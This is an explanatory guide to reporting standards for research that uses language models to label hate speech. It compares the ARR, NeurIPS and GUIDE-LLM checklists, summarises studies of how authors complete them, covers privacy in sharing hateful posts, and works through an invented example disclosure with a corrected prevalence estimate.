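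The answer to question C2 could reveal the most about how a team arrived at its labels. ARR asks authors to report the settings that didn't work as well as the best ones, and not to tune settings on the test data. Choosing a prompt is similar to tuning settings, so a conscientious author would list the rejected prompts and say which posts they used to choose between them. But the question doesn't mention prompts, and an author who reports only the temperature can still answer "yes".

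D1 in part D requires the full text of the annotators' instructions even if three students label only 2,000 posts, but oddly, no question explicitly requires the prompt when a model labels two million. E1 comes closest, since it includes AI assistants used in research, but a sentence about help with grammar would also satisfy it.

ACL Rolling Review (ARR) last revised the checklist for its October 2024 cycle, and that version appears to be current. A summary on ACL's *Researchers* page had the same five parts in July 2026, and the changes ARR introduced in October 2026 concern submission caps and reviewing duties. Authors should still read the live form before they submit.

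A justified "no" isn't a reason for rejection. For example, if a provider doesn't publish its model's parameter count, saying so is a sufficient answer to C1. Papers that systematically lack both section references and justifications face desk rejection (rejection without review). Misleading answers can also lead to desk rejection, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Starting with EMNLP 2025, one of the largest of these conferences, accepted papers include their completed checklists as published appendices.

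### More specific standards

The checklist for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, includes a question about LLMs used in a paper's core methods. Dong and colleagues say this question partly covers the model's role. ICWSM, a conference on social media research, has its own checklist, which is worth consulting before submitting a hate speech study there.

GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for behavioural and social science, is the best fit for LLM labelling. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) presents the checklist, which was developed through a Delphi study, in which experts rate proposals in several rounds. First, 68 experts rated 29 candidate items. After revisions, 80 experts voted on 22 items, and the final checklist contains the 14 that more than two thirds supported. It applies only where an LLM is integral to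 the research, so purely editorial uses are exempt.

The table uses Dong and colleagues' comparison of the standards.

| Detail | ARR | NeurIPS | GUIDE-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Model's role in the study | No | Partly | Partly |
| Date of access | No | No | Yes |
| Full prompt | No | Partly | Yes |
| Temperature and other settings | Partly | Partly | Yes |
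| Number of runs and variation | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Whether the provider plans to retire the model | No | No | No |
| How to check results after retirement | No | No | No |

The ARR column slightly understates what ARR asks authors to disclose, since E1 partly covers the model's role and a strict reading of C2 would include the prompt. Even so, an author could answer every ARR question satisfactorily and still leave readers unable to rerun the labelling.

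GUIDE-LLM also has an item on human validation of the model's output, which 85% of the experts supported. It sets no minimum sample or score, so a paper can satisfy it with a weak test. A more serious problem for hate speech research is that two important items failed the vote. An item on bias that could affect the conclusions had 60% support, and one on comparing the model with others had 49%. Some experts said informally that they voted for items that apply to nearly every study and rejected others they considered valuable.

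The online form still lists the item on bias and the comparison with other models as optional. A study that compares communities, languages or periods should treat the bias item as compulsory, since error rates that differ between them can create a false difference in the results. The comparison with other models shows whether the finding depends on one product.

Baltes and 21 colleagues set more demanding guidelines for software engineering, last revised in June 2026. They classify annotation by LLMs as a separate type of study and distinguish what authors must do from what they should do. Their eight guidelines include validating the output against human judgement and running an open model as a baseline. They also specify which details belong in the paper and which can go in supplementary files.

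One set of guidelines for research on human–computer interaction calls for disclosing a prompt according to how central it is to the paper's claims. Baltes and colleagues want fuller disclosure, with exceptions for privacy and confidentiality. For LLM labelling, both rules lead to disclosing the prompt, because it contains the definition of the category and every claim about hate depends on that definition.

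Dong and colleagues have also proposed a checklist, which adds the model's retirement date and a plan for what happens afterwards. Researchers can release the outputs, name an open-weight substitute and report its results, or state plainly that exact replication will be impossible. But the checklist is meant for any use of a model and has no item on comparing labels with human ones. A hate speech team would do best to start from GUIDE-LLM, include the optional items on bias and other models, and add the retirement plan.

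### How well authors fill in checklists

Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, used the published EMNLP checklists to test whether authors take them seriously. They extracted 73,922 responses from 3,214 papers and examined 2,074 cases in the conference's main track where authors had answered "no" and had to give an explanation. They classed 44.9% of the explanations as poor, meaning blank or no more than ten words long.

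Word count is a crude test of an explanation. One of the paper's own examples, that the authors used the artifacts under their original licence, has eight words and would fail. The 213 blank answers are stronger evidence of carelessness, but they are only about 10% of the total.

Some authors also contradicted themselves, for instance by answering that they had used no human annotators but that an ethics board had approved the work with those annotators. The paper's detailed results show such contradictions in 281 of 1,809 main-track papers (15.5%) and in 18.1% of papers in Findings, a second track for accepted work. These figures are the ones to use, rather than the 6% given in the abstract. Most of the contradictions were in the checklist's section on data and other artifacts, and only 0.7% of main-track papers had one in the section on AI assistants.

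On E1, 324 main-track papers (18% of the track) had a "no" answer although their authors had used AI assistants. Of these answers, 3% had no explanation and 44% had a brief one. One author in the sample explained that the team had used tools such as Grammarly only for small corrections, which ACL's policy doesn't require anyone to disclose. Because E1 covers both writing help and research use, its answers can't show how many papers failed to describe a model that labelled or otherwise produced their data.

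Authors did better on the part about computational experiments, which includes C4 on software and settings. "Yes" answers were common there, and poor explanations were rarer than in any other part. On C4, Findings papers answered "yes" about 2 percentage points less often than main-track papers. But a "yes" only means that the authors pointed to a section. Jinnath and Zhao found papers that answered the question about risks by citing a limitations section that discussed only technical details. They did not systematically check whether the cited sections contained the promised information.

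Reporting on human coders is uneven too. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, examined 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. For each task they calculated the share of applicable details that the paper reported:

reporting score = (applicable details reported) / (applicable details)

Papers frequently described how the authors recruited coders, what expertise the coders had and how much they labelled. Papers often omitted the coders' training, language proficiency, pay and social background, how the team settled disagreements, and the agreement score. Reporting improved over the period, which includes the introduction of the ARR checklist in 2022, but other habits also changed, so the checklist may not be the cause.

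These omissions weaken an LLM study where readers most need evidence, because a model that matches the human labels may only share the coders' bias. Kunilovskaya and colleagues consider five details of coders' social background applicable when a task is subjective, as hate labelling is.

Their study is also an example of well-disclosed LLM labelling. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract the details from the papers, published the full prompt, and tested the model on 72 tasks that people had coded. Alpha was 0.61 between the model and the final human labels, and 0.59 between the human coders. This level of agreement supports the broad patterns but is too low to put much weight on an exact rate for any one detail.

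### Repairs, and the case against longer checklists

Jinnath and Zhao propose that the form should disable follow-up questions once an author answers "no" to the main one, which would prevent most contradictions. They also want it to reject blank explanations and set a minimum word count. The first two changes would take almost no effort. A minimum length is less promising, since an author who doesn't care can pad a sentence, and the form would reject an honest short answer. They also ask reviewers to look harder at the question about risks, which 53% of authors had dismissed. None of these changes would add a question about models that label data, which the form lacks.

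There is a reasonable case against adding questions. Critics quoted in *The use and methodological reporting of large language models in qualitative research* warn that checklists can encourage superficial compliance, and the EMNLP answers suggest that this already happens. Feuerriegel and colleagues halved their list partly because experts kept asking for a short one. Dong and colleagues worry about the burden on teams with little money. They want authors to report what they spent on a model but warn reviewers not to treat low spending as a weakness.

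These objections apply more to long checklists than to this question. ARR could add a part that appears only when a model has labelled data, just as part D applies only when people have. That part could ask for the version, the date, the location of the prompt and the result of the human check instead of a "yes". An author can tick "yes" without thinking, but has to look up an exact version, and a reviewer can see at once if it is missing.

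Stating plainly what a study does not report is better than giving a vague answer. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) includes a completed GUIDE-LLM for its own study, which states that parameter counts were not reported and that the model names used might later refer to something else. This shows anyone who wants to replicate the work where the problems will be.

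### Limits on sharing hateful posts

Researchers can be open about the model without publishing every post it labeled. Hateful posts often name the people they attack, and the people who wrote them can be identifiable too. A public file that marks someone's posts as hateful could expose that person to retaliation, possibly over a wrong label.

In answering ARR's questions on data, authors should state the platform's terms, explain how they removed names and other identifiers, and justify the legal basis if they used posts without consent. Removing the username may not be enough, because anyone can paste a sentence into a search engine and find its author. If posts remain traceable this way, ARR expects the paper to discuss the possible harm. Offensive content isn't itself a problem when it is the subject of the research.

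Some platforms also forbid researchers to infer protected traits such as gender or sexual orientation. This can conflict with the checks for uneven errors described earlier, which may require knowing which group a post's author belongs to. With matched texts written by volunteers, researchers can test for dialect bias without guessing any user's identity.

A sensible arrangement is to publish the code, prompt, post identifiers and labels, where the platform's terms and the risk to users allow it, and to share the posts' text only with researchers who sign a data agreement. The model's raw output can also be published if it is just a 1 or a 0. If the model explained its labels, the output may quote the posts and needs the same protection as their text. Examples in the paper should be paraphrased, and identified as paraphrases, unless the exact wording matters to the argument.

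### A model disclosure

Suppose a team studies whether hate speech on a forum changed after a new moderation rule. The study, the model and all the numbers below are invented.

> (1) A language model labelled all 200,000 comments in the study as hateful or not hateful, half of them from before the rule change and half from after. People labelled only the sample described in (7). (2) We used Example LM 3, snapshot example-lm-3-2026-02-10, through the provider's API from 4 to 6 May 2026. The provider does not publish the model's size and plans to retire this snapshot in May 2027. (3) We sent each comment in a separate request, without memory, web search or fine-tuning. (4) We set the temperature to 0 and the maximum output to 5 tokens, and labelled the collection once. In three runs on 1,000 comments, 98.6% received the same label every time. (5) Appendix A contains the system message and the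 full prompt, with the same codebook that our human coders used. We compared two models and four prompts on 300 pilot comments from outside the collection, and registered our choice before labelling the collection. (6) The model refused or gave an invalid answer for 412 comments. We stored these as "not hateful" and kept them eligible for human coding. (7) From each period, three trained coders labelled random samples of 200 flagged comments and 800 others, without seeing the model's labels. Alpha between coders was 0.71. Appendix B describes their training, pay and backgrounds. (8) The model's precision was 60% before the change and 62% after, and its weighted recall was 79% and 83%. Appendix C gives errors by target group. (9) The model flagged 6.0% of comments before the change and 7.5% after, a rise of 1.5 percentage points. After correction with the human labels, prevalence was 4.5%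 and 5.6%, a rise of 1.0 points when calculated before rounding (95% interval −0.1 to 2.2). (10) We have published our code, the comment identifiers, the raw outputs and the human labels. Researchers can request the text under a data agreement. (11) We removed usernames before sending comments to the provider, whose contract forbids it from training on them. The provider gave us no funding or free access.

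In the sample from before the change, human coders judged 120 of the 200 flagged comments and 8 of the 800 others to be hateful, so the corrected prevalence was 0.06 × 0.60 + 0.94 × 0.01 = 4.5%. After the change, the counts were 124 and 8, which gives 0.075 × 0.62 + 0.925 × 0.01 = 5.6%. On the model's labels alone, the rise has a margin of error of only 0.2 points and seems certain. The corrected interval for the rise includes zero, so the team can't claim that hate rose. A paper that disclosed everything except the human check would have reported a finding that its evidence doesn't support.

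The next table matches each part of the disclosure to the standards and gives the question a reviewer can ask if that part is missing.

| Part | GUIDE-LLM | ARR | If it is missing, ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Role | A.1, A.2 | E1 | Which labels came from a model, and did people check any of them? |
| 2. Version and dates | B.1, B.2 | C1, partly C4 | Which snapshot was it, and can anyone still run it? |
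| 3. Separate requests | B.2, B.4, B.5 | None | Could other posts or a web search have influenced a label? |
| 4. Settings and runs | B.3 | C2, C3, C4 | How many labels change when the model runs again? |
| 5. Prompt and how it was chosen | C.1, C.2 | Partly C2 | How many prompts and models did the team try, and on which posts? |
| 6. Refusals | E.2 | None | What happened to posts without a valid label? |
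| 7. Human coding | E.1 | D1–D5, B6 | How did the team select these posts, and could the coders see the model's labels? |
| 8. Errors by group and period | E.1, optional item on bias | Partly C3 | Are the error rates equal in the groups or periods under comparison? |
| 9. Corrected result | None | Partly C3 | Does the finding survive correction for the model's errors? |
| 10. Shared material | F.1 | B2–B4 | Can someone repeat the analysis without the model? |
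| 11. Privacy and interests | D.1, G.1 | Partly B4 | Who received the posts, and did the provider support the study? |

Dong and colleagues advise reviewers to request missing details rather than reject a paper for lacking them. This works for the model version, prompt, settings and refusals, which a careful team can find in its logs within a day. Reviewers who want further experiments should first say which claim depends on them. Testing a second model is worthwhile if the paper generalises about LLMs, but may add little if a good human-coded sample already corrects the estimate.

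A missing human-coded sample is more serious, because no explanation can replace one. If nobody coded a random sample from each period, the forum study would need one to keep its claim about a rise. If coders saw the model's labels first, other people would have to code the posts again.
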